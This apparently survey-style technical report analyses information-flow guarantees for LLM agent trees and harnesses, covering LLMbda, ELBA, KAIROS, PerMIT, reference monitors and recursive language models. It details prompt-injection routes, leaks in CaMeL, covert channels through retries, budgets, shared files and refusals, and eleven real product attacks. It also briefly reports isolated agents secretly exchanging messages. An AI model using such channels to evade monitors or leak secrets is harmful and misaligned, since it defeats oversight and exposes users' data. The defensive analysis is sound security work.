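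The same count limits how much an attacker can send in. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, give the example of an agent that sorts an untrusted email into one of n categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The sender can influence which category the agent picks, which gives them at most log₂ n bits of control, but they cannot insert their own text. Treating the category as trusted is an endorsement, a deliberate decision to trust a value from an untrusted source. Garby and colleagues provide a way for a program to enforce the fixed list of categories, but leave a formal proof of the bound to future work.

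### The LLMbda calculus

The tree theorem has a short proof on paper, but it requires the firm to fix every path in advance. Many agents instead write code while they run and then execute it. Garby and colleagues proved a related theorem for every program in the LLMbda calculus, a small language designed for such agents. They checked the proofs in Lean, a proof tool comparable to the one used for seL4.

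A program in LLMbda has a current conversation with a language model, which is a list of messages. It can send a message or receive the model's reply, which may be code that the program then runs. "Fork" copies the conversation, does some work in the copy, then discards the copy and keeps only the result. "Clear" empties the conversation. To run a step of a tree, a program forks, clears the copy, sends the sub-question and returns the answer. Without the clear, the step's conversation would include everything in its parent's conversation.

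Every value in the language carries a label. In the simplest version, a label can contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. When a program combines values, the result gets all their labels, and a conversation accumulates the labels of the messages sent in it. If S2's conversation contains the memo, every reply in it carries S, even if the reply is only "hello". Code that the model writes there runs under S, so whatever it computes also carries S.

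Labels have to cover decisions as well as data. In one of the paper's examples, a program tells the model that x is false. If a secret is true, the program then sends a second message in the same conversation, saying that x is true. The interpreter, the software that runs LLMbda programs, stops at the second message. Marking the conversation as secret instead would reveal the secret, because the mark would appear only if the secret were true.

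Labels block very little unless a tool checks them, for example by refusing to send money if the account number is labeled U. Programmers write these checks in the language itself.

### What LLMbda's theorems guarantee

The main theorem for a tree is a form of noninterference. It concerns an observer who may see only values with certain labels. If two starting points differ only in what the observer may not see, then in the ideal case the observer would see the same distribution of results from both.

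However, LLMbda programs can run forever or stop at a failed check, and whether they do may depend on a secret. Garby and colleagues therefore prove a weaker property called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. It requires the two distributions to be compatible, meaning that letting some of the unfinished runs finish could make them equal.

Suppose that with one memo a program returns "yes" in 50% of runs, returns "no" in 30%, and never finishes in the other 20%. With another memo, the figures are 40%, 50% and 10%. The larger figure for each answer is 50%, and these add up to 100%, so the distributions are compatible. If the second memo had given "yes" in 20% of runs and "no" in 70%, the larger figures would have added up to 120%, and the distributions could not have been made to match however the unfinished runs were completed.

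The statistical distance between two compatible distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is at most the average of their chances of not finishing. In the compatible example, both this limit and the actual distance are 15%. If every run finishes, the distributions are equal. The weaker property is therefore nearly as good as the ideal one for a program that rarely gets stuck, provided that an attacker can't run it repeatedly.

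The tree proof could compare two runs step by step, but LLMbda programs can generate new code, so the two runs may execute different programs. Garby and colleagues instead define a third way of running a program, which skips any computation as soon as its label becomes invisible to the observer and substitutes a dummy value. The skipping version gives the same distribution for both starting points, because it never uses what differs between them. It also gives each visible result at least as much probability as the ordinary version does. Both ordinary distributions are therefore bounded above by a single distribution, which makes them compatible.

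An endorsement can remove U from a value but not S, so it weakens the protection against untrusted data. In a further theorem, Garby and colleagues prove that it does not weaken the protection of secrets, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. They also show that an endorsement has no effect in code built from data that still carries U, because the surrounding code adds U back to the result. An attacker who slips an endorsement into generated code therefore gains nothing unless somebody has already endorsed the text that the code came from.

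These theorems hold for every possible model. The proofs represent the model as an arbitrary rule that assigns a probability to each reply, given the conversation so far. The interpreter instead uses an oracle, a table that holds a reply for every conversation and every point in the run. Garby and colleagues prove that filling in the table at random, with the model's probabilities, and then running the interpreter gives exactly the distribution in the theory. The call to a real model over the network counts as one such oracle.

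This is the calculus's version of the assumption that an answer depends only on the context shown. Lean cannot check whether a company's servers satisfy it, and the code that makes the network call is outside the proofs.

Garby and colleagues believe their software for running agents is the first to have machine-checked security theorems about its own executable code. They acknowledge that the calculus treats all data sources as part of the program, whereas real agents call outside tools, and that people still have to label each source correctly and put checks on the tools that matter. An agent's plan may also endorse too much, and two attacks in the paper's benchmark succeeded that way.

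### Two leaks in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues motivate their approach with two leaks they found in CaMeL, a well-known defence against prompt injection. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request without reading any untrusted data, and another reads the untrusted data but cannot call tools. CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and tracks labels, much as LLMbda's does.

One leak comes from a branch the program does not take. Suppose an agent must not reveal whether a bank balance is above some threshold. The program starts with two public variables, "tmp" and "rich", both true. If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets tmp to false. Then, if tmp is still true, it sets rich to false. If rich is still true after that, it sends an email.

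| | Balance above the threshold | Balance below it |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Sets tmp to false and marks it secret | Changes nothing, so tmp stays true and public |
| Second test | Skips the assignment, so rich stays true and public | Sets rich to false, still public |
| Third test | Sends the email | Sends nothing |

Either way, rich ends up public and matches the secret. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to the variable, so a skipped assignment leaves the label unchanged. Garby and colleagues trace this trick to work by Fenton in 1974. Their calculus avoids it by stopping a run whenever a secret decides whether something public changes, as in the example of the second message.

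The other leak is outside CaMeL's interpreter. If an attempt fails, an ordinary Python loop starts another, and nothing tracks labels in that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can release one bit. Termination-insensitive guarantees allow one bit per run, but the loop can repeat the run with a different test each time and leak the whole secret. For example, 20 attempts are enough to find an amount between 0 and a million if each one halves the range.

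According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers knew about this loop and tried to reduce the risk by censoring error messages, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues put their own agent's retry loop inside the language. The agent practises on an artificial version of its tools and data until its program works, and only then uses the real ones. Errors from the practice runs cannot carry real secrets, because the artificial data contains none.

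The firm's harness could have the same fault. Suppose it restarts the whole round of questions whenever S2 returns something outside its three permitted values. S3 then fetches the supplier's page again, and the supplier can count the visits. S2 can therefore send the supplier a message by varying how many times it fails, even though the assembler never puts any of the memo into S3's context. The theorem does not cover this harness because it assumes that the order of steps is fixed before the run. To restore the guarantee, the harness could run S3 only once, before S2, and retry S2 alone.

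### Language-Based Agent Control

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) take a more general approach. They require an agent to act by writing programs in a typed language, and the type checker rejects unsafe programs before they run. Their implementation, ELBA, uses Haskell, where a program's type shows what kinds of effect it may have, such as reading a file or contacting a server.

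One of their examples is an agent that compiles bibliographies and must take every entry from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts only values of a type called "Trusted Bib", and the only way to get one is to fetch it from DBLP. The agent can sort and filter entries, but a program that writes an invented entry fails type checking.

An agent can write a program that calls another agent, so ELBA can build trees. The new agent sees only the text of a task and some data, not its parent's variables or surrounding code. A parent can give it less authority than the parent has, but not more.

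The soundness theorem extends any property the language enforces for every well-typed program to every well-typed program that calls agents. To prove this, Zhou and colleagues replace each agent call with ordinary code that gets a program from an oracle, checks its type, and runs it only if the check succeeds. The result is an ordinary well-typed program that makes the same tool calls, so the language's existing guarantee applies to it. The proof is by induction on how deeply agents may call other agents. As in LLMbda, the model can be any oracle.

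Unlike Garby and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues do not prove noninterference themselves. They use LIO to control information flow. LIO is an existing Haskell library that tracks labels and stops a program when it tries to write something its labels forbid. A tree built this way therefore depends on LIO's proofs, on the Haskell type checker, and on whoever wrote the types to express the firm's policy.

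Their proof also leaves out the model's randomness, which they consider irrelevant to the properties they study. Randomness would matter for the tree theorem. Their theorem covers which sequences of tool calls are possible, but a memo might leave every sequence possible and still make some more likely, and somebody who watched enough runs would notice.

The theorem applies only if the whole application, including the code that decides when to retry, is written in the typed language. CaMeL's Python loop would not meet this condition. ELBA retries only when a program fails the type check, before that program has called any tools.

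Zhou and colleagues tested the system on the Slack tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. They altered the code so that any agent that read an attacker's text received it as instructions, which meant the test didn't depend on whether an attack fooled the model. This is close to the tree theorem's assumption that a step may do anything. With label checks on, all 735 attacks failed for each of four models, while up to 42% succeeded with the checks off. The benchmark had scored 29 of the runs with checks on as successes for the attacker, but a manual review found that those attacks had failed.

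However, the agents completed only 294 to 351 of 735 tasks with the checks on, depending on the model, compared with 494 to 558 without them. Some of the legitimate tasks required flows that the policy forbade.

### Slices of data for each role

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes Agentic Redux, a design in which agents share one body of data but each sees only part of it. An expert first writes an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and rules in a domain such as medical billing. From this, the designer works out which data fields each process reads or writes. Each role gets the fields its processes need, which form its slice.

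Agents cannot change the data directly. They propose changes to a central component, the meta-agent, which accepts a change only if the resulting data satisfies every rule. For example, a rule might limit total spending to $100,000. If one agent proposes to spend $45,000 and another $60,000, the meta-agent will accept only one of the proposals. Sterling proves that if the data satisfies the rules at the start, it always will, whatever the agents propose. This guarantee is unconditional in the same sense as the tree theorem, but it concerns the state of the data, not who can learn what.

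The result closest to the tree theorem is agent confinement. Sterling defines an agent as a function of its slice and a sequence of outside responses, such as replies from a model, and assumes that the responses do not depend on the data. If two versions of the data agree on an agent's slice, the agent makes the same proposal in both. This follows directly from the definition and corresponds to the single line in the tree proof where the same context and draws give the same output.

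Sterling says a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix that contains the proofs. He caught errors in earlier versions and believes the current proofs are correct. He doesn't report checking them with a proof tool, but that matters little for a result this direct.

Confinement has no counterpart to the tree proof's induction over earlier steps, so it does not rule out influence that builds up over several proposals. For example, Sterling points out that if the meta-agent accepts a change to a field that one role shares with another, the second role's agent sees the new value the next time it runs. A designer could trace such routes by listing which roles share fields, much as the tree theorem traces which steps can reach which.

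Refusals can also leak information, even between roles that share no fields. Suppose one agent has spent $60,000, and a second agent, which cannot see that figure, proposes to spend $45,000. The meta-agent refuses. When the second agent next looks at its slice, it sees that the money is still unspent. If the budget is the only rule that could have stopped it, it can infer that others have spent more than $55,000. It could work out the exact figure by proposing different amounts, just as CaMeL's retry loop could extract a bank balance.

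## Must the router, the context assembler and the memory store be trusted?

The tree theorem assumes that each step receives its permitted documents and answers and nothing else. Several programs in the harness control what each step receives, but not all of them could break the guarantee. A program belongs to the TCB if arbitrary behavior by that program could make the guarantee fail.

Whether a part must be trusted depends on what it receives, what it can change, and whether the firm is concerned with confidentiality or integrity. The confidentiality guarantee is that the memo does not influence S3's context. A part can break this guarantee only if it has some information about the memo and can affect S3. The integrity guarantee is that S2's context depends only on R's question and the memo. A part that can write to S2's context can break this guarantee without receiving the supplier's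 page, because anything it adds comes from a source the firm did not name.

Suppose a small program puts a standard introduction at the top of every context and receives no documents. It can't reveal the memo to S3, but it could insert an instruction for S2 to misreport the board's limits. So it is in the TCB for integrity but not for confidentiality.

Parts outside the TCB must also be harmless in combination. If one untrusted part has access to the memo and another controls when S3 runs, neither can leak anything alone, but they can together if they exchange messages. The seL4 proofs likewise assume that programs outside the kernel may work together.

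The table applies the test to the firm's harness. The router has two rows because a designer can split it into a part that proposes and a part that enforces.

| Part | Could it leak the memo to S3? | Could it corrupt S2's context? | What would take it out of the TCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context assembler | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Router, enforcing half | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Router, proposing half | Only if it receives something derived from the memo | Only if it receives something derived from the web page | Planning before any step reads a document |
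| Memory store | Yes | Yes | Hashes and encryption, in part |
| Answer parser | Only if it keeps text between steps | Only if it keeps text between steps | A fresh copy for each step |
| Log | Only if S3 can read it | Only if S2 can read it | No route from the log to any step |
| Budget counter | Yes, if S2 and S3 share it | Yes, if S2 and S3 share it | A separate, fixed allowance for each step |
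| Shared tools, such as a file system | Yes | Yes | A separate copy for each step |

### The context assembler

The assembler receives the memo and writes S3's context, so it is in the TCB on both counts. The firm could run a separate copy for each step and give each copy only that step's documents. But some program would have to choose the documents for each copy, which is the assembler's most sensitive job. Each copy could also still add words of its own.

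The simplest failure is that the assembler includes material that doesn't belong in a context. Suppose it saves time by storing each finished context under the wording of its question, and R asks both S2 and S3, "What does this document say about price?" The assembler then sends S3 the context it built for S2, including the memo. A programmer could look for such faults by putting a random word in the memo and searching every other context for it. This would catch copied text but miss subtler influence, such as a change in the memo altering the order of items in another context.

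Text can also escape its delimiters, the markers that show where a document or answer begins and ends. R's final context contains three sub-answers, each under a heading that names its step. If S3's answer contains a copy of S2's heading followed by an invented price limit, R may attribute that limit to S2. The isolation theorem still holds, since the firm allowed S3 to influence R, but the narrower guarantee that R can tell its sources apart fails. The damage is worse if another program uses the headings to decide which documents a later step may open, because the supplier's text could then change the permissions.

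The assembler can guarantee that markers are placed correctly whatever S3 writes, for example by altering any marker it finds inside an answer before pasting the answer in. That guarantee is unconditional, but the assembler cannot make a model respect the markers, so R's attention to them is behaviour-dependent. Christodorescu and colleagues list the separation of instructions from data inside a model as an open problem. They add that even a model that ignored every planted instruction could be misled by planted facts, because it has to use the data to do its job.

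Error messages are easy to overlook because programmers write them for themselves. If S2 returns something outside its three permitted answers and the harness sends R an error that quotes the rejected text, R receives the text the check was meant to block. A retry does similar damage if the assembler adds a list of "errors so far" to every new context, including S3's.

A refusal can carry information even if it quotes nothing. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, considers an agent that asks for a protected file. If the reply is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent learns that the file exists and can pass this on in a later message that contains nothing from the file. Software that tracks only the data returned by successful requests does not link that message to the refusal.

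A harness can avoid most of this by checking the firm's grid before it looks in the store. Every refusal then depends only on the grid, which the firm fixed before the run, so it reveals nothing about what any document contains. To hide whether a document exists, the harness must also give the same reply for a forbidden document as for a missing one. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to an AI agent's long-term memory. When the agent asks to read an item, the harness returns the same opaque reference whether the item is untrusted, unknown or absent.

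### The two halves of a router

A router's decisions have no effect until some part of the harness acts on them, so a designer can have them checked first by splitting the router into a proposing half and an enforcing half. The proposing half writes a plan, such as "ask S3 about prices, with the web page, after S2". The enforcing half looks up S3's row in the grid and rejects any plan that gives S3 the memo. It also fetches the documents, because the proposing half could bypass the check if it could open them itself.

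The proposing half can then be as complicated as the designer likes, even a language model, without being able to put the memo in S3's context. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) divides authority in a similar way to monitor a single agent. A written policy decides most of the agent's actions, and a "decision oracle", by default another language model, decides those the policy leaves open. The oracle cannot release an action that the policy forbids.

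An untrusted proposing half can still spoil the answer. It might send the question about debts to a weak model or run the steps in a wasteful order. To guarantee that its recommendation is sound, the firm has to trust both halves.

The division protects the memo only if the proposing half schedules the other steps before it reads S2's answer. Otherwise, its choice of order can depend on the memo, and the enforcing half checks only which documents go where. Three questions can run in six orders, so someone who observed the order could learn up to log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, about the memo. The supplier can infer part of the order from the time of S3's request.

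The firm can prevent this by having the router write its whole plan as soon as R has asked its questions, before any step reads a document, or by having the enforcing half fix the order and number of steps. Neither option works if the router needs to adapt its plan to the answers, so its designer then has to count the information that the router's choices carry.

### The memory store

An unprotected memory store is in the TCB for both guarantees, because it could return one document in place of another. Two standard cryptographic tools reduce how much the firm depends on the store.

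A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a record's contents. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. The enforcing half can keep the hash of every document and answer, recompute it after each retrieval, and reject the record if the two differ. The store can then supply only the right record or none. The firm's tree needs ten hashes, totaling 320 bytes, for three documents and the seven outputs that later steps receive. The check protects confidentiality as well as integrity, because a store that has the memo can no longer insert it into the supplier's page.

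If the harness encrypts the memo and keeps the key elsewhere, the store has access only to the memo's approximate length. The TCB then includes the encryption code and whatever holds the key.

A plain hash can reveal the contents of a short record. S2 may return only one of three answers, so anyone who has the hash of its answer can hash all three and see which one matches. The harness can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash.

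Neither tool takes the store out of the TCB completely. For example, the store can still return a stale record, such as last month's memo, and the enforcing half can detect the substitution only if it holds the hash of the current version. Many systems keep each hash beside its record, and an old record still matches its old hash. Restoring the list of hashes from a backup creates the same problem, because the list is then out of date.

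Deletion is harder to deal with because a hash cannot bring back a missing record, and its absence can convey information. A store that could read the memo might withhold the web page whenever the board's price was above 40 million, so S3's context would depend on the memo. If the harness stops the whole run when any retrieval fails, S3 never receives the incomplete context, although the supplier may still notice that no request arrived. The store might also keep records that the firm told it to delete, but if the firm encrypted them, it can destroy the key.

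Finally, the store receives every request, so anyone who controls it can see which records the harness opens and when. In the firm's tree, the requests are the same in every run, so they reveal nothing. But if the memo had an appendix that S2 opened only when the price exceeded a certain figure, a request for the appendix would reveal that the price was above that figure, even if every record were encrypted. Fetching every record every time would hide the pattern, which takes little work for three documents but a lot for an archive.

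### Pointers as capabilities

When a step uses a pointer in place of a longer text, the harness needs a rule for when to open it. The simplest rule is to open any pointer that a step presents. Any step that holds the pointer can then read the text, so the pointer is a capability like those in seL4.

This rule fails if steps can guess pointers. Suppose the harness calls the accounts "document 1", the memo "document 2" and the web page "document 3". S3 has a pointer to document 3 but writes a sub-question about document 2. The harness opens the memo for the step that answers the sub-question, and the answer goes back to S3. The isolation guarantee has failed, even though the code worked as its programmer intended.

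Long random pointers prevent guessing. With 128 random bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pointers, so a trillion guesses would have only about a 3 × 10⁻²⁷ chance of finding a given one. But they don't prevent copying, because any step that reads a pointer can use it or pass it on. In a tree with several rounds of questions, S2 could include the memo's pointer in its answer and R could repeat it to S3. A harness can't easily enforce a ban like seL4's on passing capabilities between groups, because a step could disguise a pointer by spelling it backwards or splitting it across two answers.

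The better solution is for the harness to hold the capabilities itself, as the seL4 kernel does. The harness can keep a numbered list of documents for each step, and look up every pointer in the list of the step that used it. S3's list contains only the web page, as item 1. If S3 uses pointer 2, the harness returns nothing, even if the memo is item 2 in S2's list. A step can easily guess a pointer, but guessing doesn't give it access to documents outside its own list.

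Record numbers can also leak information. If the harness assigns them from one shared counter, S3 can tell from the next number it receives how many records other steps have created. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by making each reference depend only on the agent's own sequence of operations. They also number trusted and untrusted items separately, so an attacker cannot shift the numbers of trusted items by adding untrusted ones.

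The harness must also keep track of who wrote each pointer. Suppose S3 copies text from the supplier's page that looks like a pointer to the memo, and the assembler automatically opens every pointer it finds. Because the assembler is allowed to read any document, it would be using its own authority on the supplier's behalf. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. The assembler can avoid this mistake by looking up the pointer in S3's list rather than in a list of everything the assembler can open.

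### Parsers, logs, budgets and shared tools

The answer parser reads the text that a step returns, determines whether it is an answer or a set of sub-questions, and picks out the pointers. It need not be in the TCB, because the tree theorem already allows a step to write anything, and a parser that receives only S1's text can do nothing that S1 could not have done by writing something else. This holds as long as the enforcing half checks the parser's output as strictly as it would check the step's own requests, and the parser keeps nothing from one step to the next. A parser that runs continuously and handles every step's text fails the second condition, because hostile text that exploited a bug in it could affect how it treats later steps. Starting a fresh process for each step solves this.

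By contrast, the program that limits S2 to three permitted answers is in the TCB for the 1.58-bit bound, because the bound depends on it. It should fail closed, which means treating anything it does not recognise as a fixed, harmless value. If it replaces a rejected answer with "unclear", R still has only three possible outcomes and the bound holds. Hempel and colleagues follow the same principle by counting an unreadable decision from their oracle as a refusal.

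A log usually contains everything, including the memo. If no step can read the log and no part of the harness consults it during the run, it cannot affect S3's context, so it is outside the TCB for the isolation guarantee. It is inside the TCB for a promise that the memo never leaves the firm, since people and monitoring services read logs. Chinaei's monitor makes its log tamper-evident by including a hash of the previous entry in each entry. This exposes a change to an old entry, but anyone who could rewrite the whole log could also recompute the hashes, so somebody has to keep a recent hash elsewhere.

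A call budget shared between steps lets one step pass information to another. Chinaei limits each tool to 100 calls per session, which is reasonable for the single agent he studies. If S2 and S3 shared such a counter, S2 could leave any number of calls from 0 to 100 for S3, and S3 could find out how many by calling until the monitor refused. This channel carries up to log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits. Giving each step a separate allowance, fixed before the run, closes the channel.

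Shared tools can carry far more. If S2 and S3 can both write to one file system, S2 can save the memo in a file and S3 can open it, however carefully the harness assembles their contexts. Restricting access to files by name is not enough if S3 can still check how much disk space is free. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages through a shared resource in July.

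### KAIROS

Several recent designs claim the properties Anderson required of a reference monitor. KAIROS runs an unmodified agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent can affect the outside world only through channels for files, network traffic and conversation with the user, and a monitor outside the virtual machine handles all of these channels.

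Hempel and colleagues state three guarantees that hold regardless of how the agent behaves and how the monitor decides.

- Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor.

- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it. The monitor can hold back a change to a file, for example, while the agent continues to work on a private copy.

- If the monitor refuses an effect, nobody outside ever observes it.

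The claim that the monitor is always invoked depends on the virtual machine having no other exits. This is a firmer basis than checking each tool call, because a script that the agent writes and runs has to use the same exits. Hempel and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the monitor is tamper-proof and small. They include the virtual machine's isolation layer, the monitor and the host computer in the TCB, and they exclude covert channels, loss of service and escapes from the virtual machine from their analysis. They also assume that the model provider does not collude with the attacker.

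Even with the three guarantees, whether the monitor releases the right effects depends on the policy, the oracle, and the assumption that the agent does not disguise data, for instance by encoding it. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 2.7% of attacks succeeded with KAIROS and 47.0% without it. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with KAIROS, but only 42.7% when the monitor refused everything that the policy did not clearly approve, and this stricter setting did not measurably improve security. These figures are evidence about the policy and the oracle only, because AgentDojo simulates its tools inside one program. The agent therefore did not run inside a virtual machine, and Hempel and colleagues had to connect their monitor through an adapter.

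KAIROS also treats everything inside the virtual machine as one unit and does not monitor temporary files there. If the firm ran its whole tree in one virtual machine, S2 and S3 could exchange files without going through the monitor. To prevent this, the firm would need a separate virtual machine for each step, with a monitor between them.

### The Agentic Reference Monitor

Chinaei's Agentic Reference Monitor is a program of about 910 lines that stands between an agent and its tools. He claims it has all three of Anderson's properties. He argues that it is always invoked because it is the agent's only connection to the tools, but later acknowledges that this depends on somebody routing every call through it, which no code can guarantee.

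The gap is wider for agents that call their tools from ordinary program code. The developer has to insert one call to the monitor before every tool use and another afterwards to record the result. If the developer forgets one, the monitor cannot detect the omission.

Chinaei claims the monitor is tamper-proof because it runs in a separate process from the model and permissions are stored in "frozen" Python objects. Freezing an object prevents accidental changes, but other code in the same process can bypass it. The protection therefore comes from the separate process, which a developer who builds the monitor into the agent's own program may not have.

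To deal with leaks through refusals, the monitor records each refusal and blocks the next tool call, in case the refusal influenced it. Chinaei says this will sometimes block harmless calls and will miss leaks that come several calls later. But the published algorithm, read literally, records the blocked call as another refusal, which would block the call after that, and so on for the rest of the session. His tests do not resolve this discrepancy, since they consist of three short scenarios he built by hand. The monitor stopped the attack in all three, while a simpler version stopped none.

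### PerMIT

PerMIT protects an agent from text that attackers have planted in its long-term memory. A separate model searches the untrusted part of the memory, and the agent receives only an opaque reference to the result. Before the agent can use the text, the harness shows the exact words to the user, or to a model in the user's place, to endorse or reject. The agent can propose seven kinds of memory operation, such as "write" and "recall", and the harness carries them out under fixed rules. A safe router has the same division between proposing and enforcing.

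Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems. Action Integrity states that every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or the exact text that the user accepted for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, with the same typed input, random draws and schedule, but possibly different untrusted text. If DT stands for everything the harness displayed for review, together with the decisions, and Beh for the agent's observable behaviour, then

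DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂)

Untrusted text can therefore influence the agent only through what the harness displayed. This guarantee is weaker than the tree theorem, under which the supplier's page cannot influence S2 at all, but it suits an agent that has to use some outside information.

Jiang and colleagues checked the main theorems in Lean for a single user and proved some extensions only on paper. In their model, the harness is always invoked because the agent has no other way to act. They note that the proofs do not show that a working harness matches the model, and do not cover timing or compromised parts of the harness. Both theorems also assume that stored items never change and always carry the correct label for their source, so the memory store is in PerMIT's TCB. Hashes could reduce that dependence, but they would have to cover the labels as well as the text. Otherwise,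 the store could relabel an attacker's text as typed by the user.

A user's approval also applies to later requests. Once the user has approved a phone number for the email tool, the agent can use it with that tool again without asking. Christodorescu and colleagues call the "always invoked" requirement complete mediation and define it as a fresh check of every request, because circumstances may have changed since an earlier approval. PerMIT's harness checks each request, but it may rely on a decision made months earlier.

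Action Integrity also assumes that each acceptance reflects what the user wants. To test how much the decision to accept matters, Jiang and colleagues accepted every request automatically. Between 0% and 10% of attacks then succeeded, depending on the agent's model. None succeeded when a language model reviewed the requests.

The theorems mainly concern integrity. They would help protect S2 from the supplier's text but would not keep the memo from S3, because PerMIT lets an agent send trusted text to any tool that it does not class as sensitive.

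### Eleven failures in working products

Christodorescu and colleagues analyse eleven attacks on AI agents and identify the security principles that failed in each. "Least privilege" means giving a program only the permissions it needs, and "human weak link" covers designs that depend on people not making mistakes. The table's last column gives the closest counterpart in a tree's harness.

| Case | Principles that failed | Closest part of a harness |
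|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, data theft | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow | Display of answers |
| Devin, exposed ports | Least privilege, information flow | Shared tools |
| ChatGPT, long-term memory | Tamper resistance, information flow | Memory store |
| Amp, command execution | Tamper resistance, information flow | Permission settings |
| DeepSeek, account takeover | Complete mediation, information flow | Display of answers |
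| Command-line tools ("Terminal DiLLMa") | Complete mediation, information flow | Display of answers |
| ChatGPT Operator, personal data | Information flow | Shared tools |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Least privilege, information flow | Shared tools |
| Cursor, leaked secrets | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance, information flow | Shared tools |
| Claude Code, data theft | Least privilege, information flow | Permission settings |
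| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix") | Least privilege, human weak link, information flow | Shared tools |

The table follows their discussion of each case. Their summary adds the human weak link for ChatGPT Operator and lists only least privilege and information flow for Cursor, but otherwise matches the table.

Information flow failed in all eleven cases, complete mediation in four and tamper resistance in three. These counts do not measure how common each failure is, because the team chose the cases as illustrations, and ten of them come from the blog of one team member, Johann Rehberger. All eleven cases involve agents with tools rather than question-decomposition trees.

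Three real products have had the same kinds of faults as the firm's imaginary harness. ChatGPT's memory feature stored text from an untrusted source and used it in later conversations, as an unprotected memory store could. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but its developers had exempted one by mistake. Amp could edit the file listing the commands it could run without approval, which is the same fault as keeping the permission grid in the store where steps leave their notes.

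## What happens when a language model does the routing?

The firm decided before the run which step would read which document. In most recent systems, a language model writes the sub-questions and chooses each child's input while the tree is running.

### How a model builds a child's context

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a tree for inputs too long for any model to read at once. The harness stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. The root model receives only the input's length, a short extract and a description of the tools, and it replies with Python code. The code can search the input, cut it into slices, and pass any slice to a function that asks another model a question. The answers go into other variables. After each round, the harness shows the root a shortened version of what the code printed, and the root writes more code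 until it has a final answer.

The method worked well on a test of 150 research questions, each with 1,000 documents attached. GPT-5 alone could not take in the 6 to 11 million tokens of input. With GPT-5 as the root and a smaller model answering the sub-questions, the system got 91.3% right.

It also leaves the choice of documents to the root's code. Suppose the firm puts its three documents in a Python list, with the accounts as item 0, the memo as item 1 and the web page as item 2. The root writes a line that sends S3 its question and item 2. If the root writes 1 by mistake, S3 gets the memo. The function accepts any text, so nothing in the harness stops this.

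The code can also pass one child's answer to another without the root reading it. In an example that Zhang and colleagues include in the root's instructions, a program goes through a book section by section and adds its findings so far to each new sub-question. That is a sensible way to read a book, but the same loop over the firm's documents would put S2's answer into S3's context.

The root also sets the number of sub-questions. One tested model made thousands of calls for basic tasks until the team added a warning to its instructions. The tree theorem requires the firm to fix a maximum in advance, and a warning does not enforce one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guardrails for these systems are still underexplored.

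The recursive models of Yang and colleagues have no Python session or stored documents. In the basic design, a child's context is only the text its parent writes for it, so the memo cannot reach a child unless something from it has already reached the parent.

With these calls, the parent waits for each answer before it writes anything more, so it cannot ask several questions in one round as R does. If a harness attached the firm's documents to such calls, the design could block only one of the memo leak and the planted instruction, depending on which question came first.

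### Writing a question and granting a document

A model that only writes questions can't pass on anything it hasn't read. R-ask reads no documents, so it is outside the TCB for keeping the memo from S3.

A model that grants documents can pass on text it has never read. The root of a Recursive Language Model might send the whole memo to S3 without printing any of it. Only the root's choice keeps the memo from S3, so the root is in the TCB for access.

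Delegation can grant access even when nobody mentions a document. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three programming agents that can start sub-agents. They ran each agent five times in each of three permission modes. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project's folder if its parent could, and not otherwise. A parent that delegates even a small job to such a sub-agent also gives it the parent's own permissions.

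| System | How a child gets its material | Can the parent pass on a document it has not read? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's tree | R writes the question, and the harness attaches the document the firm listed | No |
| Recursive model with call and return | The parent writes the whole context | No |
| Recursive Language Model | The root's code sends any part of the stored input | Yes |
| Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | The sub-agent has its parent's permissions | Yes |

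To take the root of a Recursive Language Model out of the TCB, the firm could have the function that makes sub-calls check the grid. But an ordinary Python string carries no record of where it came from, so once the root's code has cut up the memo and joined the pieces to the supplier's text, the function has no way to determine which source each part came from. The harness would need strings whose labels survive cutting and joining, as the labels on values in the LLMbda calculus do. Alternatively, the harness could give the root only pointers and open them after checking the grid, but then the root's code could no longer search or slice the text.

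### The probabilistic TCB

If the model stays in the TCB, the guarantee is only as good as the model's decisions. Christodorescu and colleagues call this a probabilistic TCB and compare it with the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs its contents as a program. Defences against many attacks depend on the bit always working. Christodorescu and colleagues ask how useful such a defence would be if the bit worked only with some probability.

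A model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. It also turns text into points in a continuous numerical space, where attackers can use optimisation methods to find wording that looks harmless but changes the routing decision.

Suppose a language model makes the 500 access decisions in a large tree, and each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that it gets all 500 right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The chance of at least one error reaches 50% after 69 decisions. To keep that chance below 1% over all 500, the model's error rate could be no higher than about 1 in 50,000.

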